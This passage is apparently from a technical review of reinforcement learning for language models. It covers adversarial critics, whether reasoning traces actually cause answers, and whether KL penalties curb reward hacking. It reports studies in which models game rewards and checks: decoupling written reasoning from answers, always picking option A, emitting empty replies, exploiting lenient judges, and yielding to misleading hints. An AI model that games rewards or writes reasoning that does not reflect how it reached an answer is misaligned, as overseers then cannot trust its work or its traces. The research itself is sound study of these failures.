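In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the critic instead reads the policy's answer and predicts its most likely fault, such as a false date in a biography or an input that would break a program. An outside validator then checks only that point. If the fault is real, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. In principle, an answer that survives the best possible critic has no fault that the validator could confirm, so the validator doesn't need to check every claim.

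RLAC needs far fewer checks than verifying every fact. For eight-sentence biographies, training an 8-billion-parameter model by verifying every fact took about 439,000 checks and made 86.7% of its facts correct, while RLAC took about 77,000 checks and reached 88.9%. Before training, 65.3% of the model's facts were correct. In each check, a validator compared a claim with Wikipedia.

The policy can still exploit a critic that stops learning. Wu and colleagues ran two further tests on a smaller model, one with a frozen critic and one with random verdicts from the validator.

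| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Random validator verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Critic trained with the policy | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

The policy trained with a frozen critic had a slightly higher share of correct facts than the one trained with a learning critic. But this was partly because it said less, and it gave fewer correct facts than before training. The policy trained with a learning critic gave more correct facts and far fewer false ones than before training. Precision can therefore rise when a policy avoids faults by leaving things out, as the medical systems did under a length penalty.

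In programming, a frozen critic's proposed tests exposed real errors 42.3% of the time at first and 33.9% after three rounds, while the trained critic's rate stayed above 39%. The final model solved 92.1% of HumanEval's 164 programming problems with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one, a difference of only two problems.

RLAC needs a reliable validator, as the random verdicts show. This makes it unsuitable for judging a poem, but many expert answers contain claims that can be looked up one at a time. In the warfarin example, the critic would have to pick out the claim that the drug's effect increases, and the validator could then check it against a medical reference.

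## Does the written reasoning still produce the answer when only the answer is rewarded?

The written reasoning does not reliably produce the answer when only the answer is rewarded. A policy can learn to answer correctly while its reasoning trace contributes little or nothing, because the reward is the same whether or not the trace led to the answer. The best measurements come from RLVR, where a program checks the answers.

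### Two routes from question to answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) treats reasoning as faithful when information flows from the prompt into the trace, and from there into the answer. Information can also pass directly from the prompt to the answer inside the model's layers, without appearing in the trace. Both routes earn the same reward if they lead to the same answer. Training reinforces the whole response, so a trace that contributed nothing to a correct answer becomes more likely along with that answer.

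The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* suggests that training might favour written reasoning only until the model can find the answer in a single pass. Early in training, written reasoning goes with higher rewards because the model can't find the answer without it. Once it can, writing out the steps earns no extra reward.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of traces failing in different ways. After training on futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, a Llama model skipped the reasoning, and its trace was just "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt. (Traces also shrank under likelihood rewards, but those rewards scored shorter traces higher.) On a small sudoku, a Qwen model wrote only that it would deduce the missing numbers from the rules, which is too vague to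 check. A policy may also have in effect settled on the answer before it writes out a complete solution, in which case the trace justifies the answer but didn't produce it.

A reasoning trace is detached when it has little or no causal effect on the answer. A detailed trace can be detached, and a vague one may still influence the answer, so Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues measure influence and clarity separately.

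### Measuring importance and sufficiency

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on the trace. The researchers cut the trace after its first $k$ tokens, force the model to answer, and record the probability $p_k$ of the answer it originally gave. With all $T$ tokens, this probability is $p_T$. Then

$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,p_T),\qquad \text{JS}(p,q)=H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right)-\tfrac12\left[H(p)+H(q)\right]$$

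Here $H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and at most 1 with base-2 logarithms.

Suppose two policies write identical traces for "What is 17 × 24?" and both answer 408, but only one needs the trace to get the answer. To stay short, the example cuts the trace only at the ends of sentences and uses invented probabilities.

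| Trace kept up to | Policy that works it out | Policy that already knows |
|---|---|---|
| "17 × 24 is 17 × 20 plus 17 × 4." | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| "17 × 20 is 340." | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| "17 × 4 is 68." | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| "340 plus 68 is 408." | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **CIR** | **0.30** | **0** |

Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether the trace leads someone else to an answer without help from the question. The researchers delete exact copies of the answer from the trace, leaving $z'$, and ask an outside model (GPT-4o-mini) to follow what remains. It does this once with the question $x$ and once without, giving answers $\hat a(x,z')$ and $\hat a(z')$:

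$$\text{SR}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat a(x,z')=\hat a(z')\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Both policies' traces would get an SR of 1, because the outside model can add 340 and 68 to get 408. The trace "I will split one factor, multiply the parts and add them" would probably get 0, because the outside model would need to see the question to reach 408.

Both measures have limitations. A model choosing between two options starts with even odds, so its CIR can't exceed about 0.31 even if the trace makes it certain. This is a good reason to prefer tasks with many possible answers, as Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues did. SR checks only for agreement, so by the formula, a trace also scores 1 if the outside model gives no answer both times.

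### Forty puzzle tasks

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzle generators with programs that score the answers. They chose tasks that the initial model solved sometimes but not always, and used GRPO to train on 20,000 examples of each.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, meaning the answer was nearly fixed before the model wrote its trace. Falls on about half the tasks suggest that RLVR does little to create a link between reasoning and answers, not that it generally weakens one. The final scores depended partly on the initial ones, with a rank correlation of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR.

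SR and CIR improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Among tasks with smaller accuracy gains, SR fell on 63%. Across all tasks, accuracy gains correlated with gains in SR (0.57), but their correlation with gains in CIR was only 0.17 and not statistically significant.

The researchers then trained the model again with a prompt that required an immediate answer. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the policy trained to reason was about 5 points less accurate than the one trained without reasoning. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate. If training without a trace works just as well, the task doesn't need one, and this comparison is stronger evidence than either measure alone because it doesn't depend on how the researchers cut the trace or which outside model they used.

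On the hardest level of the MATH dataset, by contrast, RLVR raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. RLVR therefore seems to strengthen the link between the written reasoning and the answer when a model can't reach the answer in a single pass.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) also found evidence that traces matter. It replaced the model's trace for each question with one of similar length from a different question. On average, this lowered the probability of the original answer in every model tested, so the models weren't using the trace merely as extra space for hidden computation. But a trace about the wrong question could mislead a model that would have answered correctly with no trace. Testing the models with an empty trace would separate this effect from the loss of the original trace.

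### Teaching the model to reason first

Reinforcement learning cannot strengthen useful traces if the model never writes any. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues therefore tried SFT first, then RLVR as before, on eight tasks where CIR and SR had both ended near zero. During SFT, the model learned to reproduce expert traces written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without seeing the final answers. The table gives approximate values at the end of training.

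| Expert traces used | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without expert traces and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets of them. The expert traces also showed the model how to solve the puzzles, so this gain doesn't prove that a stronger link between reasoning and answers improves accuracy. Still, strikingly few demonstrations were enough to change the model's own traces.

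SFT doesn't always keep later training from shortening the reasoning trace. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained models to predict which research ideas would succeed. Without SFT on reasoning traces, one policy stopped writing any reasoning partway through reinforcement learning, while still collecting rewards for correct formatting. SFT prevented this with the same algorithm, but with a different one, Dr. GRPO, the traces shrank even after SFT.

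### Adding the two measures to the reward

The other remedy needs no expert traces. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues added either measure to the reward for the answer:

$$r=r_{\text{answer}}+\alpha\,\text{SR}\qquad\text{or}\qquad r=r_{\text{answer}}+\beta\,\text{CIR}$$

A weight of 1 worked best for both rewards. Cutting each trace at only ten points saved computation when calculating CIR. Adding either reward to RLVR raised both measures and kept accuracy about the same as with RLVR alone. On tasks where the initial model was almost always wrong, the extra reward didn't reliably improve accuracy, since it contains no information about how to solve the task.

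### Can a policy game these measures?

A trace can raise SR by repeating the question, because the outside model can then solve the problem itself. The researchers expected this, so they also calculated a stricter score after removing paraphrases of the question. That score rose too, so repetition doesn't explain the whole gain.

Some of their sample traces are worrying in other ways. One task asks for the fewest swaps that make a string of zeros and ones alternate. A policy trained with the CIR reward listed 39 three-digit numbers with no calculation behind them, then answered 557, which wasn't among them. A policy trained with the SR reward decided that 11111000000 needed ten swaps for either alternating pattern, then concluded that the minimum was −1. The correct answer is 3. We can't tell from a few samples how common this is, but both traces contain concrete steps, one of the features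 the researchers used as a sign of quality.

CIR also penalizes checking. In the multiplication example, two more sentences verifying 408 would lengthen the trace without adding to the sum, lowering CIR from 0.30 to 0.20. A policy can raise its score by leaving out checks or by saving useful information for the end.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, found that CIR training does produce short, uninformative traces. They trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. They also measured how often the model acknowledged a misleading hint, such as an answer attributed to a professor, when the hint had changed its answer. In the table, informative steps are those that Gemini-2.5-Flash judged useful.

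| Reward | Trace length (tokens) | Informative steps | Accuracy on new puzzles | Hints acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1,890 | 52% | 41.8% | 18.8% |
| Answer and CIR | 316 | 31% | 34.2% | 10.7% |
| Answer and CRoS | 1,762 | 54% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

After training with CIR, only 30% of traces explicitly derived the answer, compared with 74% after training with CRoS. Yu, Chen and colleagues explain that a policy can earn the CIR reward by putting so little information in the trace that its answer is close to a guess, and a guess is likely to change wherever the trace is cut. Their SR-trained policy reached 43.8% accuracy, slightly higher than the answer-only policy, but acknowledged only 13.3% of hints.

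These results conflict with Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues' finding that the CIR reward improves traces without lowering accuracy. A possible reason is that the Qwen model often wrote almost empty traces under plain RLVR, so adding any useful content raised CIR. Gemma already wrote long traces, so shortening them was an easy way to raise it. The studies also used different tasks, and Yu, Chen and colleagues gave the extra reward only to correct responses.

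CRoS avoids removing content by shuffling the lines of the trace instead. It measures how much this lowers the average log-probability $\ell$ of the original answer $a$, using a frozen copy of the initial model:

$$F=\ell(a\mid x,z)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(a\mid x,\tilde z_j)$$

where the $\tilde z_j$ are shuffled versions of the trace. A policy might exploit this by listing several candidate answers and always putting its choice last, because shuffling would then confuse the scorer however poor the reasoning was. Yu, Chen and colleagues did find a different cost. The CRoS policy gave in to misleading hints more often than the answer-only policy (a sycophancy score of 0.218 against 0.139) and declined fewer unanswerable questions. They suggest that a model relying more on its trace is also more easily misled by what gets into it.

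An answer can also depend on the presence of a trace without depending on its content. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that decides whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. Without a trace, the model spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23% with a trace. Removing the trace therefore changes how the model works as a whole, so Mendi and Bent also replaced the reasoning with neutral filler text. They then tried rewarding correct decisions that changed when the trace was cut short, but this training did not improve the model's decisions by more than the variation between runs.

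### When the working is right and the answer is wrong

In detached reasoning, the answer may even contradict the trace. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) uses school mathematics problems converted into multiple-choice questions. During training, the correct option was always A, so a policy could earn full reward by solving the problem or by always choosing A. In the test questions, the correct option was in a random position.

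Asked how much more one juice box costs than another, one trained model correctly worked out a difference of $2, which was option D, and then answered A. The table shows how often a trace reached the right number but the model chose the wrong option, first according to a program that reads the last number in the trace and then according to a GPT-4.1-mini judge. The control models trained on the same questions with the options shuffled.

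| Model | Control: program / judge | Always A in training: program / judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% / 11.4% | 28.6% / 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% / 5.7% | 19.3% / 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% / 4.0% | 4.4% / 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% / 2.5% | 1.7% / 5.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5% / 2.2% | 15.6% / 29.1% |

The two methods disagree widely on the 3B model. The judge solves each problem itself before it assesses the trace, so it may give credit for reasoning that never reached the answer, as judges did for near-empty responses. The program's figure is the safer estimate, though the program misses traces that end with some other number.

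The training order probably made the effect stronger. The models trained first on giving only a letter, then on answering before reasoning, and finally on reasoning before answering, so they could have learned to choose A before any reasoning could influence the choice. The experiment shows that a model can write correct reasoning and still choose its answer by another rule, but it doesn't show that ordinary RLVR would separate the two as sharply.

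After 200 more training steps with shuffled options, the judge's figure fell to 0.7% for the 3B model but was still 25.4% for the 1.5B model. On general-knowledge questions, two of the three 1.5B models still chose A about 84% of the time.

In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that a model's recall of facts competes with its reasoning to generate answers, which would explain why final answers often contradict the written reasoning. They tested this by inserting misleading cues into the reasoning and corrupting the answers that models remember. Their training method suppresses recall while reinforcement learning rewards the answer, so that a memorized answer earns less credit.

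Bottman and Oblomkov found a related gap between what a model represents and what it answers. Some of their policies learned to claim that a statement followed from a set of rules because nobody checked that claim. In a simple version of the task, a small classifier that had been fitted to the model's internal activations before training could still recover the true answer after the policy stopped giving it.

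### Right answers from invalid methods

A trace can be important and sufficient without being valid. On one MATH problem, the model trained by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues had to find the area between two V-shaped lines. The region is a square with an area of 4.5. The model mistook it for a triangle, used the wrong corners, and calculated ½ × 6 × 1.5 = 4.5. An outside model could follow these steps to the right answer, and a checker that grades only the final answer would give full reward.

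*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) calls a solution hacked when it reaches the right answer by replacing an essential step with a shortcut, such as guessing, searching through numbers or recalling a formula. For example, on a physics problem about the shape of a hanging elastic rope, the model got stuck, recalled that the answer was a parabola, and added a two-line justification.

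The dataset contains 3,528 solutions by 11 models to competition problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects. Three strong models voted on whether each solution was hacked, and no model voted on its own solutions.

| Model | Correct answers | Share of correct answers flagged as hacked | Correct and not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
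| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7 | 23.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6 | 17.8 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.0 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 19.5 | 30.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam problems. Models seem to take shortcuts mostly when they can't derive the answer.

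Ren, Zhai and colleagues tested the panel on 300 solutions labelled by experts with PhDs. It missed 39% of the solutions that the experts called hacked and flagged 17% of those they called clean. The researchers conclude that all their rates are lower bounds. That holds for the labelled sample, where about 35% of solutions were hacked. But with the same error rates, the panel would overestimate hacking wherever fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacked, which may include most of the models in the table. The panel flagged so few easy solutions that its error rates clearly vary, so the reported rates are best read as rough estimates.

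Whether some cases are hacks also depends on what counts as cheating. In the paper's main mathematical example, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size and tried nearby primes until the product matched. Ren, Zhai and colleagues count this as a hack because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the matching product proves the answer correct. The rope solution is a clearer failure, because the model recalled the result it was supposed to derive.

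The researchers then told three models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline to answer. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were correct and not flagged fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. So most of the lost accuracy came from solutions the panel considered hacked. The study tested finished models, so it can't show that answer-based rewards caused the shortcuts. But a checker that evaluates only the answer would give full reward to every correct hacked answer.

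### Few measurements exist for reference-based rewards

No one seems to have published measurements of CIR or SR for policies trained with overlap rewards, likelihood rewards, judges or learned critics. The closest evidence is the warm-start experiment by Kwiatkowski and colleagues, in which a model that kept writing traces predicted the expert's proofs no better than a model trained without traces. Those traces were probably detached, but the experiment compared separately trained models, whereas CIR is measured by cutting the trace within one model.

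A likelihood reward resembles CIR if the trainer subtracts the score for an empty trace, as RLPR does. But it scores the reference answer, and the policy can write a different answer even when its trace supports the reference. *R2IF* (2026) comes closer to measuring sufficiency. Its tasks involve calling software functions, and a separate student model attempts each task using the policy's trace. The policy's reward is the student's success rate minus a baseline rate measured in advance. Scoring each attempt still requires known correct calls.

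Overlap rewards, critics and judges that score only the final answer constrain the reasoning trace no more than RLVR does. Detached reasoning is therefore likely under these rewards too, and perhaps more common when expert answers are long, because the model can do some of its reasoning while writing the answer. Nobody appears to have tested this.

The formulas for CIR and SR also need changes before they can work on long answers. The probability of a long answer is already tiny, and cutting the trace can hardly lower it further, so CIR would be close to zero even if the trace had determined everything the answer said. Using the average log-probability per token, as CRoS does, would avoid this. SR has a similar problem because two correct prose answers rarely match word for word, and asking a judge whether they agree would bring back the judge's errors. Short references such as a diagnosis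 or a drug name avoid both problems, so researchers could already repeat the 40-task experiment on such questions with a judge or a likelihood reward.

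## Does a KL penalty toward the initial model prevent exploitation?

A KL penalty can stop a policy from adopting exploits that the initial model almost never produces, but only with a much larger coefficient than most reasoning studies use. A coefficient that large also limits the improvement developers want from training, while a small one barely slows an exploit.

### Where training ends up with a penalty

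The penalty charges the policy $\pi$ for giving responses different probabilities from the initial model $\pi_0$. If $r(y)$ is the reward for a response $y$, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, training maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

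$$J(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}\right]=\beta\log Z-\beta D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities in $\pi^*$ sum to 1. The term $\beta\log Z$ is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. So the best possible policy is $\pi^*$, the initial model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$.

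Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as Bayes' rule. The initial model is the prior belief about what a good response looks like, and $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence from the reward. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, even if the reward were perfect. With it, the policy keeps some of the initial model's variety. But with a small $\beta$, even small differences in reward count as overwhelming evidence, and if the reward is flawed, the update will be too. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$.

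The constant $Z$ cancels when the formula compares two responses, a form that *GARDO* (2025) uses to explain reward hacking in image generators:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose an exploit earns 0.5 more reward than ordinary responses, and its initial odds are one in a million.

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share of responses at the optimum |
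|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 0.04 | 268,000 | 21% |
| 0.01 | $5\times10^{21}$ | practically all |
| 0.001 | $10^{217}$ | practically all |

*OThink-MR1* (2025) gives 0.04 as GRPO's default KL coefficient, $\beta$. The exploit appears in half of all responses when $\beta$ is about 0.036. At 0.001, the value Kwiatkowski and colleagues used on their short-answer datasets, the penalty gives almost no protection at the optimum.

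A policy that always writes the same exploit, which had probability $q$ under the initial model, has a KL divergence of $\log(1/q)$ from that model. For a one-in-a-million response, this is 13.8 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits). At $\beta=0.001$, the penalty is 0.014, while the exploit gains 0.5 in reward.

In practice, the penalty is often weaker still. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained with a checker that gave 100 for a correct answer and 10 for a wrong one in the right format. Their KL coefficient of 0.001 was equivalent to 0.00001 with rewards scaled from 0 to 1.

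GRPO's normalization has a similar effect. If the rewards in a group differ only because some responses use an exploit, the reward gap after normalization is at least 2. Even at $\beta=0.1$, a gap of 2 multiplies the odds of the exploit by about 485 million. The formula is only approximate here, because the normalized gap changes as the exploit becomes more common.

### A small coefficient mostly delays the exploit

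If the optimum offers no protection, any protection has to come from ending the run early. In a simplified model, a small coefficient delays the exploit only slightly. Suppose each unit of training raises the exploit's log-odds by the reward gap, minus $\beta$ times the distance the log-odds have already moved. With the same gap of 0.5, the exploit goes from one in a million responses to half of all responses in 27.6 units without a penalty, 28.0 units at $\beta=0.001$ and 32.3 units at $\beta=0.01$.

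Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found in experiments that the penalty worked much like stopping early. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true standard and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then trained policies on the smaller models' scores and tracked the large model's score. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence from the initial policy, the true score followed

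$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. This curve rises, peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and then falls.

When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the true score at any given divergence stayed the same. The penalty only made the true score level off earlier. At the same divergence, the smaller reward model gave higher scores to policies trained with the penalty, which widened the gap between its score and the true score. They therefore set the penalty to zero in their other experiments, but warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

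Stopping at the peak requires knowing where it is, and Gao and colleagues needed the true scores to fit the curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives an upper bound on performance for a given KL budget and shows that it is achievable. Its law fits experiments that use a 70-billion-parameter model as the true standard, with an $R^2$ of 97–99%. A developer could use such a law to choose a KL budget, but would still need trustworthy scores to fit the law.

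### Limits that exploits can slip under

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a policy can gain a lot of reward without moving far from the initial model if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare.

Suppose the policy gives responses with rewards above some high value $t$ with probability $10/t$, which raises its average reward by about 10 or more. If the initial model produces such responses with probability $1/t^2$, as under a heavy tail, the KL divergence between them is below 0.1 nats at $t=1{,}000$ and below 0.0002 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. If that probability is $e^{-t}$, as under a light tail, the divergence is about 10 nats in both cases. Under a heavy tail, the reward can grow without limit while the policy stays almost identical to the initial model and is no more useful.

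Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found their scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models scored highly. Using the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

They point out that a bounded reward rules out this kind of failure. Overlap scores, probabilities and yes-or-no verdicts all lie between 0 and 1, and a log-probability can't exceed zero. Heavy tails are therefore a smaller threat to reference-based rewards than exploits that raise the reward moderately and diverge too little from the initial model for the penalty to deter them.

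*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) tested a hard limit, instead of a penalty, on divergence from the initial model, Mixtral. The policy played a teacher in a chat, the initial model played the student, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. The limit for a whole 256-token conversation was 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

The policy still learned to output nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty turns. After that, the initial model also assigned high probability to silence, so further empty turns added little divergence. GPT-3.5 chose the initial model's conversations over the 10-nat policy's 84.7% of the time and over the 20-nat policy's 88.7%.

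### Other ways to measure the distance

The KL divergence charges a response for the logarithm of how much more probable it has become. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose using the chi-squared divergence, which charges for the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-1\right]$$

Their objective subtracts $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the reward. If a policy always writes a response that the initial model gives one time in a million, the KL penalty is $13.8\beta$ and the chi-squared penalty is $1{,}000\lambda$. With both coefficients at 0.001, the chi-squared penalty is 1, twice the exploit's gain of 0.5. But if the initial model gives the response 10% of the time, the penalties are $2.3\beta$ and $3\lambda$, so replacing KL with chi-squared makes little difference.

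Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties on a language model. A small reward model supplied the reward, and a larger one served as the true standard. The figures are medians over five runs, with standard deviations.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

Both penalties prevented a severe loss, and the difference between them is small. This is consistent with the results of Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at the same divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compared policies at the end of training, where a penalty that acts like early stopping will look very good. A run without a penalty might have done as well if stopped early. Laidlaw and colleagues also picked the best coefficient for each penalty by the true reward, which developers usually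 can't measure.

Their theory suggests setting $\lambda$ to $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward on the initial policy's responses and $\rho$ is its correlation with the true reward. If a judge accepts 30% of the initial responses and its verdicts have a correlation of 0.9 with the truth, $\lambda$ is about 0.2. An expert could estimate $\rho$ by grading a sample of initial responses, which takes much less work than grading throughout training.

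### Why many reasoning recipes drop the penalty

The usual reason for the KL penalty comes from training on human preferences, where the reward model learns from responses that a particular model wrote, so its scores are less reliable for very different responses. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that this reason does not apply when a program can check the answer, and that the penalty may then hold the policy back.

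Some papers drop the KL penalty for practical reasons. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which trains a medical reasoning model, set the coefficient to zero because the policy moved far from the initial model anyway and keeping a second copy used computing power. *TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* (2025) found that removing the penalty improved a model that answers questions about videos. *OThink-MR1* keeps the penalty but starts with a small coefficient and raises it during training, on the grounds that a large one limits exploration early and a small one causes instability later.

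Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the projects that dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. They warn that dropping it with reward models or judges risks reward hacking. The argument for dropping the penalty depends on a reliable checker, and a judge is not reliable even when it has the reference answer.

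### Judges that accept empty or false answers

Experiments give little evidence that the penalty protects against judge exploits. Liu and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against a 14-billion-parameter judge with coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Exploitation, as scored by gpt-oss-120b, was similar in every case. The formula predicts this, since their GRPO normalizes rewards and none of these coefficients is large compared with a gap of 2.

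Damani and colleagues saw the same pattern with policies that could rewrite their own test. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded a model for certainty in its own answers, without a reference. Its ablations included KL coefficients of 0 and 0.005, and it reports similarly poor performance in all configurations.

A larger coefficient should help with judge exploits that are rare in the initial model. Only 19 of the 174,760 untrained responses in Lyu and colleagues' experiments resembled an exploit, so a model that wrote only such responses would have a KL divergence of 9.1 nats from the initial model. Suppose the judge accepted these responses 90% of the time and honest attempts 30% of the time. Without normalization, the coefficient would have to be above 0.066 to keep the exploit below half of all responses. The divergence can rise noticeably even when the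 penalty is too small to prevent the exploit, and it did surge in Zhao and colleagues' run as the model collapsed onto one phrase.

Ackermann and colleagues tested a different safeguard in a setting close to this one. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters learned school mathematics from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that could see the correct answer. In the unprotected run, the true reward collapsed at about the time that the gradient, the size of the update that training called for, increased sharply. They therefore subtracted a penalty on the gradient:

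$$\max_\pi\; J-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2$$

Here $J$ is the average reward and $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers training away from narrow peaks, where a slight change in the response changes the reward a lot. In the experiments, it prevented the collapse and worked better than a KL penalty. It also kept policies from concentrating on the format when the reward combined format and correctness.

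Their theory assumes continuous actions rather than tokens, and they do not show that the method avoids broad regions where the reward is wrong. A judge that accepts nearly any empty response may create such a region.

### Reasoning traces that shrink

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested the penalty directly against trace collapse. Their main runs on proofs and general instructions had no KL penalty. They repeated these runs on both models with increasing coefficients. In separate runs, they penalized short traces instead, by adding

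$$R_l(z)=c\cdot\min(|z|-l_0,\,0)$$

to the reward, where $|z|$ is the length of the trace. The threshold $l_0$ was 100, 150, 300 or 500 tokens. They set $c$ to roughly cancel what the policy gained by shortening its trace, dividing the rise in reward over the first 40 steps by the fall in length.

In the main runs, Llama's score on proofs under the average log-probability reward rose from −1.29 to −1.12 while its trace shrank from 474 tokens to 9. If the whole change had happened in the first 40 steps, $c$ would have been about 0.0004 per token, and with a threshold of 300 tokens, a nine-token trace would have lost about 0.11.

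Both methods kept the traces from collapsing, for both models and both datasets. But the log-probability of the expert's answer fell as the KL coefficient or the length threshold increased, so preserving the trace gave up part of the improvement that came with collapse. Kwiatkowski and colleagues show the size of this loss in training curves but don't report numbers for it.

This performance measure is nearly the same as the reward, so any constraint that blocks the easiest way to raise the reward will tend to lower measured performance. Having people or a strong model grade the proofs would show whether the longer traces made them better or worse.

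*Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) uses a KL term that measures the distance between two distributions over traces within the method, not the distance from the initial model. Accuracy dropped to 27.4% when the KL coefficient was cut to 0.1, but the drop is little evidence about whether staying near the initial model helps.

### Answers that grow longer or shorter

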